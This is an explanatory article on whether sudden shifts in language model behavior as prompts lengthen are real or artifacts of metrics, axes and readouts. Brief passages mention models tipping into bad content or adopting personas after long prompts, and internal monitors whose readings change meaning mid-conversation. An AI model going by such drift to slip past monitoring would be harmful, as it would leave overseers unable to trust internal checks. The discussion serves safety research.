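# Abrupt changes in language model behavior as context grows: real discontinuities or effects of measurement

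## How context changes a fixed model, and where sudden changes are reported

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word-part that could come next. Its developers set the network's internal numbers, called weights, during training, and the weights stay fixed in ordinary use. The input text still varies, so the same model may answer a question differently when a hundred worked examples precede it.

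In several quite different experiments, researchers who lengthened a prompt step by step have reported that a model's behavior, or some quantity inside the network, barely changes over a long stretch of added text and then shifts within a short one. Researchers disagree about whether such jumps occur in the network itself or result from the score, cutoff or plot used to measure a gradual change.

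### From a prompt to an answer

Language models read text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows that English tokens mostly match words, while a German title of 12 words breaks into 27 tokens. The context is all the text the model uses to predict the next token. In a chat, it includes the operator's standing instructions, the user's messages and whatever the model has already written. Context length, written N, is the number of tokens in the context or, where the prompt consists mainly of worked examples, the number of examples. Current models accept contexts of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

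Researchers often call a worked example a "shot". A few-shot prompt puts a handful of solved questions before the real one, and a zero-shot prompt has none. Jurafsky and Martin advise using only a small number of examples because the gains diminish. They also note that examples with wrong answers can still help, which suggests that examples mostly convey the task and the format. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) studies many-shot prompts, in which dozens or hundreds of examples keep changing the model's behavior. Much of the evidence on sudden change comes from many-shot prompts.

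In-context learning is a change in a model's behavior that the prompt alone causes. Jurafsky and Martin explain that only the context and the activations (the numbers the network computes to produce an answer) differ, and that whatever the model picked up is lost when the conversation ends. The weights stay fixed, so they cannot cause a sudden change in behavior as the context grows. The model's output probabilities are a fixed function of the text it is given. The dispute is over whether that function and the activations change abruptly or smoothly as the text gets longer.

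One pass through the network runs as follows. Software cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. The network transforms these vectors in stages and ends with one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

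p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

After the words "So long and thanks for", the model in Jurafsky and Martin's illustration gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest probability (the argmax) at every step, here "all". The University of Washington course slides *Large Language Models* call this a local argmax, since the best token at each step may not produce the best whole sentence. The alternative is to draw a token at random, weighted by the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how likely the draw is to pick a token other than the top one. With either method, the chosen token is added to the context and the model runs again to predict the next one.

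The argmax discards much of the information in the probability distribution. It returns "all" at a probability of 0.44 and would also return it at 0.99. If the top two tokens had probabilities of 0.39 and 0.38, shifting 0.01 from the first to the second would change the answer.

### Log-odds and the sigmoid

Many experiments narrow the answer to two options. Bigelow and colleagues, for instance, ask a model whether a given statement is something it would say, and then read off the logits for Yes and No. With only those two tokens in play, softmax simplifies to

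p(Yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), where x = z_Yes − z_No

The function on the right is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its input, x, is the log-odds of Yes, ln(p/(1−p)). In the textbook illustration, the log-odds of "all" against "the" are ln(0.44/0.33), or about 0.29.

Log-odds of −2 correspond to a probability of about 12%, log-odds of 0 to 50%, and log-odds of 2 to about 88%. The curve flattens further out, so going from −6 to −4, also a step of 2, raises the probability only from about 0.25% to 1.8%. A quantity that climbs steadily in log-odds will therefore look, on a plot of probability, as if it stayed nearly flat for a while and then rose suddenly.

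Log-odds are useful here because independent pieces of evidence add on that scale. Suppose a joking writer is twice as likely as a serious one to write a particular line. By Bayes' rule, reading that line adds ln 2, about 0.69, to the log-odds that the writer is joking, whatever the reader thought before. This raises the probability from 0.7% to 1.3% if the log-odds were −5, but from 50% to 67% if they were 0.

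### Inside the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the work of one layer as a sum (leaving out some rescaling steps):

vector after the layer = vector before it + attention update + MLP update

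Each token position has its own vector, called the residual stream, which is the sum of the token's starting vector and the updates from every layer so far. After the last layer, a matrix multiplication converts this vector into logits. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is a small network that transforms each position's vector separately.

Attention heads move information between positions, which is how the rest of the context affects the final prediction. A head compares the current position with itself and each earlier one by taking a dot product of two vectors. A softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and the head adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current one. Each extra token in the prompt adds another position that can take some of this weight. Because each head has its own softmax, steep curves can arise inside the network,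 whatever metric researchers use to evaluate the output.

A representation is the vector of activations that a model computes for a token at a given layer. It depends on the surrounding text. For example, the token "bank" starts with the same vector in sentences about rivers and loans, but its vectors in later layers differ between the two. When researchers say that a model's internal state changes with context, they usually mean that its representations change.

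### Probes, projections and steering

Nobody can look at a vector of several thousand numbers and see what is in it, so researchers rely on a few standard instruments.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's representations to recover some property, such as whether a sentence is true. It computes a weighted sum of the activations and applies a cutoff to get a yes or no. A successful probe shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues stress that later layers may not use information that a probe can extract.

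Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors differs most. Plotting the vectors on the top two directions gives a two-dimensional picture of a high-dimensional arrangement. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, use such plots heavily but acknowledge that PCA has known pitfalls. One is that a structure can exist without appearing in the usual plot. In one of their experiments, the pattern of interest lay in the third and fourth directions.

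In activation steering, an experimenter adds a vector v, scaled by a strength α, to the residual stream h during the forward pass, giving h + αv, and observes how the output changes. A common choice for v is the average activation on prompts that show a behavior minus the average on prompts that do not. If the output shifts as predicted, the direction of v has some causal influence, which a probe alone cannot show. The evidence is still imperfect because, as Barez and colleagues caution, one added vector can disturb several things at once.

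### Four kinds of reported jump

Reports of sudden change come from experiments that share little beyond a fixed model and a growing prompt. Bigelow and colleagues fill prompts with examples of a persona, such as a narcissist, or of sentiment labels with their meanings swapped, and report that the model adopts the new pattern slowly at first and then quickly. Park and colleagues give a model long sequences of ordinary words whose order follows a hidden graph, and report that the words' representations abruptly rearrange themselves into the shape of that graph. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replay conversations to a model. They find that an internal direction that at first separates factual answers from non-factual ones can later sort them the wrong way round. In *Competition for attention predicts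 good-to-bad tipping in AI*, Johnson and Huo (2026) study how text that a model generates itself can start out acceptable (the Earth is round) and then tip into bad content (the Earth is flat).

These studies report jumps in different things. The persona work plots the probability of an answer, and the graph work tracks how a set of vectors is arranged. The factuality work measures position along a single direction fitted in advance. The tipping work plots the labels, good or bad, that people or other models give to pieces of finished text. A single explanation might cover all of these jumps, but the shape of the curves doesn't guarantee it.

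### The question

A readout is the rule that turns a model's internal state or its probabilities into the number a researcher reports. The sigmoid, the argmax and the cutoff on a probe are all parts of readouts, and all are nonlinear, meaning that equal changes in the input do not produce equal changes in the output. When a plotted curve jumps as N grows, the question is whether the model's internal state changed quickly or a gradual change passed through a nonlinear readout.

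Researchers have debated the same question about model size. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, trace the debate to Jason Wei and colleagues, who described abilities that are absent in small models and appear abruptly in large ones, and to Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who replied that the abruptness came from the choice of metric. Berti and colleagues criticize both sides for arguing over benchmark curves. In their view, an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for a real reorganization, and the most convincing evidence would be an internal mechanism that explains the ability and changes the behavior when an experimenter intervenes on it. Barez and colleagues judge that metric choice explains some of the reported cases but not others, since sharp transitions also appear in continuous measures and in internal representations. They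 add that behavior and internals need not change at the same moment or equally abruptly.

Those verdicts concern training and scale, and they do not necessarily apply to a fixed model reading a longer prompt. Context length is in some ways easier to study. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) treat the dispute over emergence as still open and observe that long contexts make shifts in behavior especially visible, because the task can stay the same while the length changes. An experimenter can also record logits and representations from one model at every value of N, whereas a study of scale has to compare models with different weights. Still, an abrupt change can reflect both a real internal change and an effect of measurement. A fast internal change can pass through a steep readout, and the steepness inside attention heads can make a change gradual at one layer and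 sharp at the next.

Whether a sudden change is real or an effect of measurement matters first for forecasting. Suppose a developer tests a model on short prompts and sees nothing wrong. If the log-odds of a harmful answer rise steadily with prompt length, a developer who records probabilities, and not just the model's answers, could extrapolate from the short tests to estimate roughly where the behavior will flip. If the model's internal state instead reorganizes abruptly at some length, the short tests may show no trend to extrapolate. Barez and colleagues describe the equivalent problem in training, where checks on intermediate versions of a model offer limited assurance about the final one.

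Growing context can also make it harder to monitor a model's internals, because the readings may change meaning during a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues warn that an internal reading of "factual" late in a conversation does not guarantee that the content is reliable. Internal signals might still give earlier warning than behavior does, if representations shift before the answers do. In research on training, however, Barez and colleagues find that nearly all the evidence for such early warnings is retrospective. Researchers already knew when the change had happened and went back through saved versions of the model to look for its precursors.

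## What "abrupt" can mean when context grows one token at a time

In mathematics, a function has a discontinuity where its value jumps however closely one zooms in. Context length, N, is a whole number of tokens, so one cannot zoom in further than the step from 100 tokens to 101. A smooth curve and a staircase can both pass through any set of measurements at whole-number values of N, so no measurement could decide between them. "Discontinuous in N" therefore has no definite meaning, and a researcher who reports an abrupt change has to mean something else.

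### Smooth networks, whole-number lengths

Unlike N, the vectors inside the network can vary continuously, and a standard transformer's outputs change smoothly with them. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that the transformer's components, including attention, softmax and the MLP, are real-analytic. A real-analytic function has derivatives of every order and equals its power series near each point, so it has no jumps or corners. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) gives the argument for a whole model with a fixed number of tokens. Each layer consists of sums, products, smooth functions such as the exponential, and divisions by numbers that are never zero. These operations keep analytic functions analytic, so every hidden state and output score is an analytic function of the vectors that encode the instruction, which is the part of the prompt the paper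 varies.

Being analytic does not prevent a function from changing steeply. For example, sigmoid(1000x) is analytic, but it rises from 10% to 90% as x increases by only 0.0044. The proof also holds the number of tokens fixed, so it does not cover a growing context, which adds a new vector at each step.

Some models are not smooth even in this sense. In a sparse mixture-of-experts model, a common design for very large networks, each expert layer contains many small networks called experts. A router scores them for each token, and only the k experts with the highest scores contribute. If a tiny change in the input makes the expert ranked k + 1 overtake the one ranked k, it replaces that expert and the layer's output jumps. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the boundaries where this happens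 have zero volume, but that a randomly drifting input almost surely hits one. It also proves that the first boundary the input hits is a tie between just two experts. Literal discontinuities in a model's internal state therefore exist. But the router selects experts separately for every token, so swaps should be common, and a single swap is a poor explanation for behavior that changes abruptly at one particular context length.

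Researchers can also interpolate between whole-number context lengths. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, give each token a duration, normally 1, and multiply its attention weight by that duration before normalizing. A token with a duration of 0.5 counts as half a token, and the trained weights don't change. They asked Llama 3 8B how many fruits a sentence mentions when the word "apple" occurs in it four times. As they shortened the duration of the apple tokens, the favored answer ranged over the numbers from 4 down to 1, and the probabilities moved continuously from one answer to the next. Across 200 such counting tasks, the models gave on average 190% more distinct answers than they would have if duration made no difference. Real prompts contain no half tokens, and this is only one of many ways to interpolate, but the experiment shows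 that a smooth path can connect the model's behavior with three apples to its behavior with four.

### Workable definitions

One usable definition calls a change abrupt if its transition width is small compared with N*. Here N* is the context length at which the new behavior reaches a probability of 50%, and the transition width is the range of context lengths over which that probability rises from 10% to 90%. A change with a width of 40 examples is gradual if N* is 50 and abrupt if N* is 5,000. The cutoff between gradual and abrupt is a convention. The ratio of width to N* also depends on how unlikely the new behavior was at the start, because a lower starting probability with the same rate of increase raises N* without changing the width.

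Many internal quantities, such as the distance between two representations, are not probabilities and have no 50% point. For these, researchers often look for a break in slope by fitting two straight segments to the curve and taking N* to be the point where the segments meet. But a two-segment fit returns a meeting point for almost any curve, including one that bends gently everywhere. A break is convincing only if the two segments fit clearly better than a smooth curve with a similar number of adjustable parameters.

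Physicists use a stricter standard for a phase transition. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (Hohm, 2026) defines it through the free energy, a quantity physicists compute by summing over all the states a system can be in. In a first-order transition, the free energy has a corner at some temperature, where its first derivative does not exist. In a second-order transition, the first derivative exists but the second does not. For a system with finitely many states, the sum has finitely many smooth terms and is therefore smooth, so corners can only appear in the limit of infinitely many parts.

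*More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009) concludes that no finite system can have a phase transition. *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (2011) is more careful, acknowledging that the argument is not a rigorous theorem and citing attempts at a theory for finite systems. Hohm's example is a bucket of water on a winter day. The bucket holds about 10^25 molecules, a finite number, so its free energy is smooth. Near 0°C, the water still changes so sharply that the change is a jump for practical purposes.

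Since nobody can measure an infinite system, the practical test is to measure at several sizes and see whether the change keeps sharpening. Perkins (2024) defines sharpness precisely in *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures*, a survey of the mathematics of such changes. The critical point is where a property has probability 1/2, and the window is the range over which that probability goes from ε to 1 − ε, for any small ε. A threshold is sharp if the window shrinks relative to the critical point as the system grows, and coarse if it does not.

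Coin flips illustrate the difference. Suppose we flip n coins, each with probability p of heads, and ask whether at least a third come up heads. The critical point is about p = 1/3. The 10%-to-90% window is about 36% of that value with 100 coins and about 3.6% with 10,000, so the threshold is sharp. If we ask instead whether at least one coin comes up heads, the critical point falls to about 0.69/n as n grows, but the window stays about 3.2 times as wide as the critical point, so the threshold does not sharpen. Perkins's general rule is to expect a sharp threshold unless the property depends on a few elements or on the presence of one small piece. For a growing context, this suggests that behavior that draws on the whole text could sharpen with the size of the task, while behavior that depends on one phrase should not.

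Physicists track such changes with an order parameter, a single number that distinguishes the phases. The density of water, for instance, drops suddenly at the boiling point. In *First numerical observation of the Berezinskii-Kosterlitz-Thouless transition in language models*, Toji, Takahashi and colleagues (2024) use a strict definition, under which the order parameter is exactly zero in one phase and nonzero in the other, and only in the infinite limit. They built a simple random grammar, not a neural network. Their order parameter measures how unevenly the generated strings use the alphabet's symbols. They varied a temperature setting and compared strings of different lengths to see whether the results scaled as a true transition requires.

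Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, ran a test of this kind on a real language model, the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia. They generated texts at different sampling temperatures, replaced each word with its part of speech, and summed the correlations between the occurrence of a proper noun at one position and at another. The sum grew in proportion to text length below a temperature of about 1, but leveled off above it. This is good evidence of a transition in the physicist's sense, because the difference between the two regimes grows without limit as texts get longer.

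In that experiment, temperature is the quantity being varied and text length is the size of the system. In a study of how behavior changes with context length, N is the quantity being varied, and sending it to infinity would only carry the model past the transition. The size must be something else, such as the number of nodes in a hidden graph, the number of possible answers or the width of the network. A researcher could then measure N* and the transition width at several sizes and check whether the transition width divided by N* falls toward zero. A single curve from one model on one task cannot show this, however steep it is.

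Machine-learning papers mostly use the term "phase transition" without such a test. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) uses it for any abrupt change in a behavior or metric. Barez and colleagues use it for qualitative shifts in general, without assuming that the shifts are discontinuous. The term alone is therefore not evidence that a paper means a phase transition in the physicist's sense.

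Under a fourth definition, a change is abrupt if the model switches between two distinct internal states. We can test for this by recording the representations produced by many different contexts of the same length N, then repeating the measurement as N grows. If the model has two distinct states, the representations form two clusters with little between them, and increasing N mainly raises the share in the new cluster. If the model changes gradually, all the representations drift together. The average representation can move at the same pace in both cases, so we can't use it to distinguish them.

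*Decision-Related Cognitive Signatures from Fast-Slow Dynamics* (Isik and Demirci, 2026) analyzes a mathematical model of repeated decisions that has this two-state structure. The hidden state is a continuous variable, s, that a slower variable and an outside input push up or down. The observer sees only +1 or −1, depending on whether s is above or below a threshold. For some settings, the model has three equilibria. The outer two can be stable, but the middle one is unstable, so a state near it almost always moves away to one side. For other settings, there is only one equilibrium, and a slow change in the input can move it smoothly across the threshold, which the observer also sees as a sudden switch from −1 to +1. An observer who sees only these outputs can't tell whether the hidden state jumped or crossed the threshold gradually.

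### Sudden causes and sudden responses

Isik and Demirci judge how abrupt a switch is by comparing it with the input that produced it. In one of their demonstrations, the input rises steadily but the hidden state changes quickly within a small part of that rise, so the response is abrupt even though its cause is gradual. In a language model's context, the cause can be abrupt too, because some tokens reveal far more than others.

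In the example of the joking writer, the reader might start at log-odds of −3.45, a probability of about 3% that the writer is joking. Ten lines that each add ln 2 raise the log-odds by about 6.9 in total and take the probability to 97% step by step. A single remark that a joker is a thousand times as likely to make as a serious writer also adds about 6.9, but it takes the probability to 97% at once. The reader applies the same rule in both cases, so the jump comes entirely from the evidence.

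A plot against N counts both kinds of line as equal steps. To attribute a jump to the model, an experimenter has to add uniform material, such as worked examples of the same kind and difficulty, or measure how much evidence each addition carries. Reordering the material is a useful check. If the jump moves with a particular sentence, that sentence probably caused it. If the jump stays near the same N whichever examples come just before it, an accumulated effect is more likely.

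### The horizontal axis

Context lengths often span several orders of magnitude, so researchers like to plot N on a logarithmic axis, where each factor of ten takes up the same distance. This changes the look of a curve considerably. Let the probability of some behavior grow in exact proportion to context length, p = N/1000:

| N | p = N/1000 | Rise since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | – |
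| 10 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1000 | 1 | 0.9 |

Each added token contributes the same 0.001, so the plot is a straight line on an ordinary axis. On a logarithmic axis, the four rows are equally spaced, and the curve is almost flat for two thirds of the way before it rises steeply. In general, the slope on a logarithmic axis is the ordinary slope multiplied by N (for natural logarithms), so the same change per token looks steeper at larger N.

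For the same reason, a logarithmic axis makes early changes look more gradual than they are. If the axis runs from 1 to 10,000, a change between N = 10 and N = 20 takes up 7.5% of the width, the same as a change between 5,000 and 10,000. On a linear axis from 0 to 10,000, the early change takes up 0.1% of the width and the late one 50%.

Log-log plots can also create an apparent break in slope. The straight line y = 1 + N/100 has the values 1.01, 1.1, 2, 11 and 101 at N = 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. On a log-log plot, it is nearly level until N is in the tens, bends around N = 100 and then climbs with a slope close to 1. A two-segment fit would place a transition near N = 100, although the only change there is that N/100 becomes larger than the constant 1.

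Either choice of axis is valid, though the logarithmic axis may be the natural one if each doubling of the context has the same effect on a model. The transition width does not depend on how the curve is plotted, so it can be used to check whether a change is abrupt. For p = N/1000, the probability passes 10% at N = 100, 50% at 500 and 90% at 900. The width is 800, or 1.6 times N*, which is too wide to call abrupt.

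The same concern arises in research on training. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, observe that earlier reports of sudden abilities relied on logarithmic plots of training compute, and ask whether a transition would also show on a linear axis. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, letter by letter, and report a distinct shift from fragments to whole words on a linear axis of training steps. This result is not evidence about context length, but plots against context length can also easily be redrawn on a linear axis.

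### Comparing whole output distributions

The definitions so far assume that the researcher has already chosen a quantity to plot, but that choice can mislead. A score such as accuracy or exact match can make a smooth change look like a jump, and it can miss a change in how the model reaches the same score. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) avoid choosing such a score by comparing the full distribution of text the model might write on either side of a given setting.

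Their procedure varies some quantity T, such as a number in the prompt, in equal steps. For each point halfway between two steps, they average the model's output distributions over the L nearest values on the left and do the same on the right. They then compute how far apart the two averages, P and Q, are. A local peak in that distance marks a candidate transition. The distances come from a family called f-divergences:

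D(P, Q) = Σ_x Q(x) f(P(x)/Q(x))

The sum runs over all possible output texts x, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so that identical distributions have a distance of zero. One member of the family is the total variation distance, ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|. Arnold and colleagues mostly use another, the linear dissimilarity, which simplifies to

D(P, Q) = ½ Σ_x (P(x) − Q(x))² / (P(x) + Q(x))

It measures how well an ideal classifier could tell which side a text came from, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfectly. If a model outputs "True" with a probability of 10% on the left and 90% on the right, and "False" otherwise, the total variation distance is 0.8 and the linear dissimilarity is 0.64.

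For neighboring settings a small step δ apart, every f-divergence with a twice-differentiable f reduces to the same quantity up to a constant factor:

D ≈ ½ f''(1) F(T) δ², where F(T) = Σ_x P(x|T) (d ln P(x|T)/dT)²

F is the Fisher information, which measures how sensitively a distribution depends on a parameter. The choice among smooth distances therefore matters little when the distributions being compared are close, and a peak in D is a peak in Fisher information. Total variation is an exception because its f has a corner at 1.

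In their simplest experiment, Arnold and colleagues gave models the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?" with different whole numbers in place of T. They sampled 10,280 ten-token answers for each number. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions, all three distances they tried peaked clearly around 42 and were fairly flat elsewhere. A chat-tuned version of Llama 3 also showed the peak. For base models, which have had no such further training, the distances stayed flat. The method located a real change in behavior without anyone grading an answer. However, the correct answer itself changes from False to True just above 42, so a model that compares numbers well should change its answer abruptly there.

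A second experiment used the bare number as the whole prompt. All the Pythia models showed a peak between 2020 and 2021, which Arnold and colleagues attribute to the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. Pythia's tokenizer encodes numbers in a range just below 2021 as one token and those from 2021 on as two, and models with other tokenizers had no peak there. The cause is abrupt, since adding one to the number changes the input from one token to two, but the curve alone doesn't distinguish this peak from the one at 42.

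A peak alone does not show what kind of change occurred. When Arnold and colleagues varied the sampling temperature of a small Pythia model, they found a peak at about 0.5, between sensible and random text. Because they also found such a peak in a basic model that draws words by overall frequency, with no interaction between words, they prefer to call the change a crossover. When they compared saved versions of a model from successive points in training, some peaks came from a single version whose outputs differed sharply from those before it, after which the model returned almost to its earlier behavior. They identified these outliers by directly comparing the versions on either side, and found that averaging over more values (a larger L) suppressed them.

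Arnold and colleagues did not vary context length. To do so, an experimenter would have to ask the same question after each shortened version of the context and compare only the answers. Comparing raw continuations at N and N + 1 tokens would produce peaks everywhere, because the most likely next word changes with almost every token of ordinary text.

A peak also does not show what changed. In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch (2025) study this problem in fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of data. They describe candidate order parameters in plain English, such as how aligned or verbose an answer is, have a language model label the outputs, and estimate what share of the total distributional change each label captures. The share cannot exceed 100%, because sorting texts into labels never makes two distributions easier to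 tell apart. The same calculation with N in place of training steps would show whether a score that jumps accounts for most of the change in a model's answers or a small part.

### What a peak in Fisher information shows

Whether a peak implies a sudden change inside the model is easy to test on paper. The calculation below does not come from Arnold and colleagues. It uses their measure on a question with two answers, Yes with probability p and No with probability 1 − p, where p = sigmoid(z(N)) and z is the log-odds. Treat N as continuous for the moment, and write p' and z' for the slopes of p and z. The sigmoid has the property that p' = p(1 − p) z'. The Fisher information is then

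F = (p')²/p + (p')²/(1 − p) = (p')² / (p(1 − p)) = p(1 − p) (z')²

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and falls toward zero on both sides. If z rises in a straight line, z' is constant and F still has a peak, exactly at the point where the two answers are equally likely. Suppose each example adds 0.1 to the log-odds and the answers are level at N = 100:

| N | Log-odds z | Slope of z | p | Fisher information |
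|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −5 | 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.00007 |
| 80 | −2 | 0.1 | 11.9% | 0.00105 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.00250 |
| 120 | 2 | 0.1 | 88.1% | 0.00105 |
| 150 | 5 | 0.1 | 99.3% | 0.00007 |

The peak is about 38 times as high as the values at N = 50 and N = 150, although every example had the same effect on the log-odds. The transition is also fairly wide, at 44 examples, or 44% of N*. With more than two answers, the same algebra gives the variance of the logits' slopes, weighted by the answers' probabilities. That variance is small when one answer has most of the probability and can be large when several share it. A peak therefore shows that the output is changing quickly, which may matter a great deal to a user, but not that anything inside the model has sped up.

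The measure can also miss a large, sudden change in the log-odds of an answer that remains improbable. If the log-odds jump from −12 to −6 at some N, p rises from 0.0006% to 0.25% and the total variation distance is about 0.0025, which would be hard to see on a plot. A jump of the same size from −3 to 3 raises p from about 5% to 95%, and the distance is 0.9.

Both problems go away if the experimenter divides F by p(1 − p), since √(F/(p(1 − p))) is the size of z', or plots the log-odds directly. Either method requires the model's own probabilities, because at p = 0.0006% a sample of 10,000 answers would most likely contain no Yes. With uniform evidence and an ordinary axis, a sudden bend in the log-odds would be a better sign of an internal change than any peak in F. It would still be an indirect sign, because the log-odds come from the last step of the network, and representations in earlier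 layers can be rearranged without affecting them.

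## How scoring rules turn gradual change into a jump

Researchers who report sudden changes have seldom plotted log-odds. They have usually plotted a test score, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, and a test score can turn a steady gain into a jump. The best-known dispute about this is the one over emergent abilities, which Jason Wei and colleagues defined in 2022 as abilities that only larger models have and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

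1. As models grow, the probability they give to each correct token rises smoothly.
2. The scores behind the reported jumps do not rise in step with that probability. Some raise it to a high power, and others record only whether the correct answer came out on top.
3. When the probability rises smoothly, such a score stays near its floor for a long stretch and then climbs steeply. A small test set makes the flat stretch look flatter, and testing only a few model sizes makes the climb look more sudden.
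4. If one rescores the same outputs in a way that follows the per-token probability, the jump disappears.

Therefore, the scoring can produce the reported jumps by itself, and the jumps are not good evidence that anything changed abruptly in the models.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that some of the emergent abilities other researchers had reported in language models appear to be artifacts of the analysis. They do not deny that language models can have such abilities, so their conclusion is narrower than the paper's title suggests.

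### The formulas

The usual training loss for a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Schaeffer and colleagues suppose that this loss falls as a power of the number of parameters, M, so that loss = (M/c)^α, with c positive and α negative. The per-token probability is then

p = exp(−(M/c)^α)

They use the power law only as an illustration, and any smooth improvement would do. Exact match is a score that gives 1 if every token of the answer is right and 0 otherwise. For an answer of L tokens whose errors are independent,

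exact match ≈ p^L

Token edit distance is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. It is approximately

edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

Suppose an answer has five tokens, and the probability of getting each one right, independently of the others, rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Exact match rises more than sevenfold, from 8% to 59%, while the average number of wrong tokens in the same outputs falls from 2 to 0.5.

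Multiple-choice questions can be scored with the multiple-choice grade or the Brier score. The multiple-choice grade is 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise, so it changes in a single step. The Brier score uses the probabilities themselves. For a question with two outcomes, Schaeffer and colleagues define it as (1 − p)², where p is the probability on the correct one. This score changes continuously with p, and lower values are better.

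### The evidence on model size

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying two 2-digit numbers and adding two 4-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. The ability to produce answers of four or five digits seemed to appear suddenly in the largest models when scored by exact match, but the same outputs improved smoothly with model size when scored by token edit distance.

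With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. As answers got longer, exact match fell roughly geometrically and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length, as the formulas predict. The result on answer length is the most persuasive because it matched a numerical prediction that could easily have failed. However, only four models were tested, and four points cannot rule out a bend in the curve between them.

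Their second body of evidence comes from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks on which many of the claimed abilities had appeared. They scored emergence automatically by comparing the total change in performance with the typical change from one model size to the next, and at most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of it. Multiple-choice grade and exact match accounted for over 92% of the cases in a list that Wei had annotated by hand. The more often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics, the less this percentage means. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, so a real jump should have shown up under the other metrics too. They also took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models jumped under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

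In the third test, they tried to create jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks called autoencoders to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then counted the share of images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, and for some cutoffs that share rose sharply at a certain network size. Networks that classify handwritten characters also seemed to acquire an ability suddenly when the score required them to classify several images in a row correctly. These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump, but not that it produced any particular jump reported in the language-model literature.

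### The same arithmetic for a growing prompt

Schaeffer and colleagues did not vary context length, but their arithmetic carries over. Suppose a model has to give a five-token answer after reading N worked examples. At each position, it chooses between the right token and one wrong one. The log-odds of the right token start at −4, and each example adds 0.1:

x(N) = −4 + 0.1N

| N | Log-odds | Probability of the right token | Argmax | Exact match over five independent tokens | Average number of wrong tokens |
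|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.8% | wrong | 0.0000002% | 4.9 |
| 20 | −2 | 11.9% | wrong | 0.0024% | 4.4 |
| 40 | 0 | 50% | tie | 3.1% | 2.5 |
| 60 | 2 | 88.1% | right | 53% | 0.6 |
| 80 | 4 | 98.2% | right | 91% | 0.1 |

The exact-match column applies when the software samples each token according to its probability. With greedy decoding, all five tokens would be wrong before N = 40 and correct after it.

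Each example changes the log-odds by the same amount, but a plot of exact match shows no visible change for about 30 examples and then climbs steeply, and a plot of the argmax shows a single step. Edit distance, the score that removed the jump in the GPT-3 experiment, also gives a curve here, because it is linear in p, which is an S-shaped function of N.

In this setting, exact match mostly delays the change. For a single token, N* is 40 examples and the transition width is 44. Exact match over five tokens gives an N* of 59 and a width of 33, and over 100 tokens it gives an N* of 90 and a width of 31. Even longer answers would hardly narrow the transition further, but every tenfold increase in length would delay it by about 23 examples. Exact match also makes the transition sharper relative to N*, but a width of 31 examples is still gradual by most standards, whereas the argmax produces a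 jump with no width at all. Exact match alone is therefore unlikely to explain a published curve that switches within two or three examples, unless each example adds a lot to the log-odds.

### Successes too rare to see

The number of questions in a test limits how small an improvement it can detect. With 100 questions, the lowest score above zero is 1%. At N = 20, the model in the table gives a fully correct answer about once in 42,000 attempts, so its score on a 100-question test will almost certainly be zero, as it will at N = 0. Even at N = 30, where exact match is 0.14%, the chance of seeing no correct answer in 100 questions is 87%. The log-odds have by then covered three quarters of the distance from −4 to 0, but the plotted score will probably still be zero.

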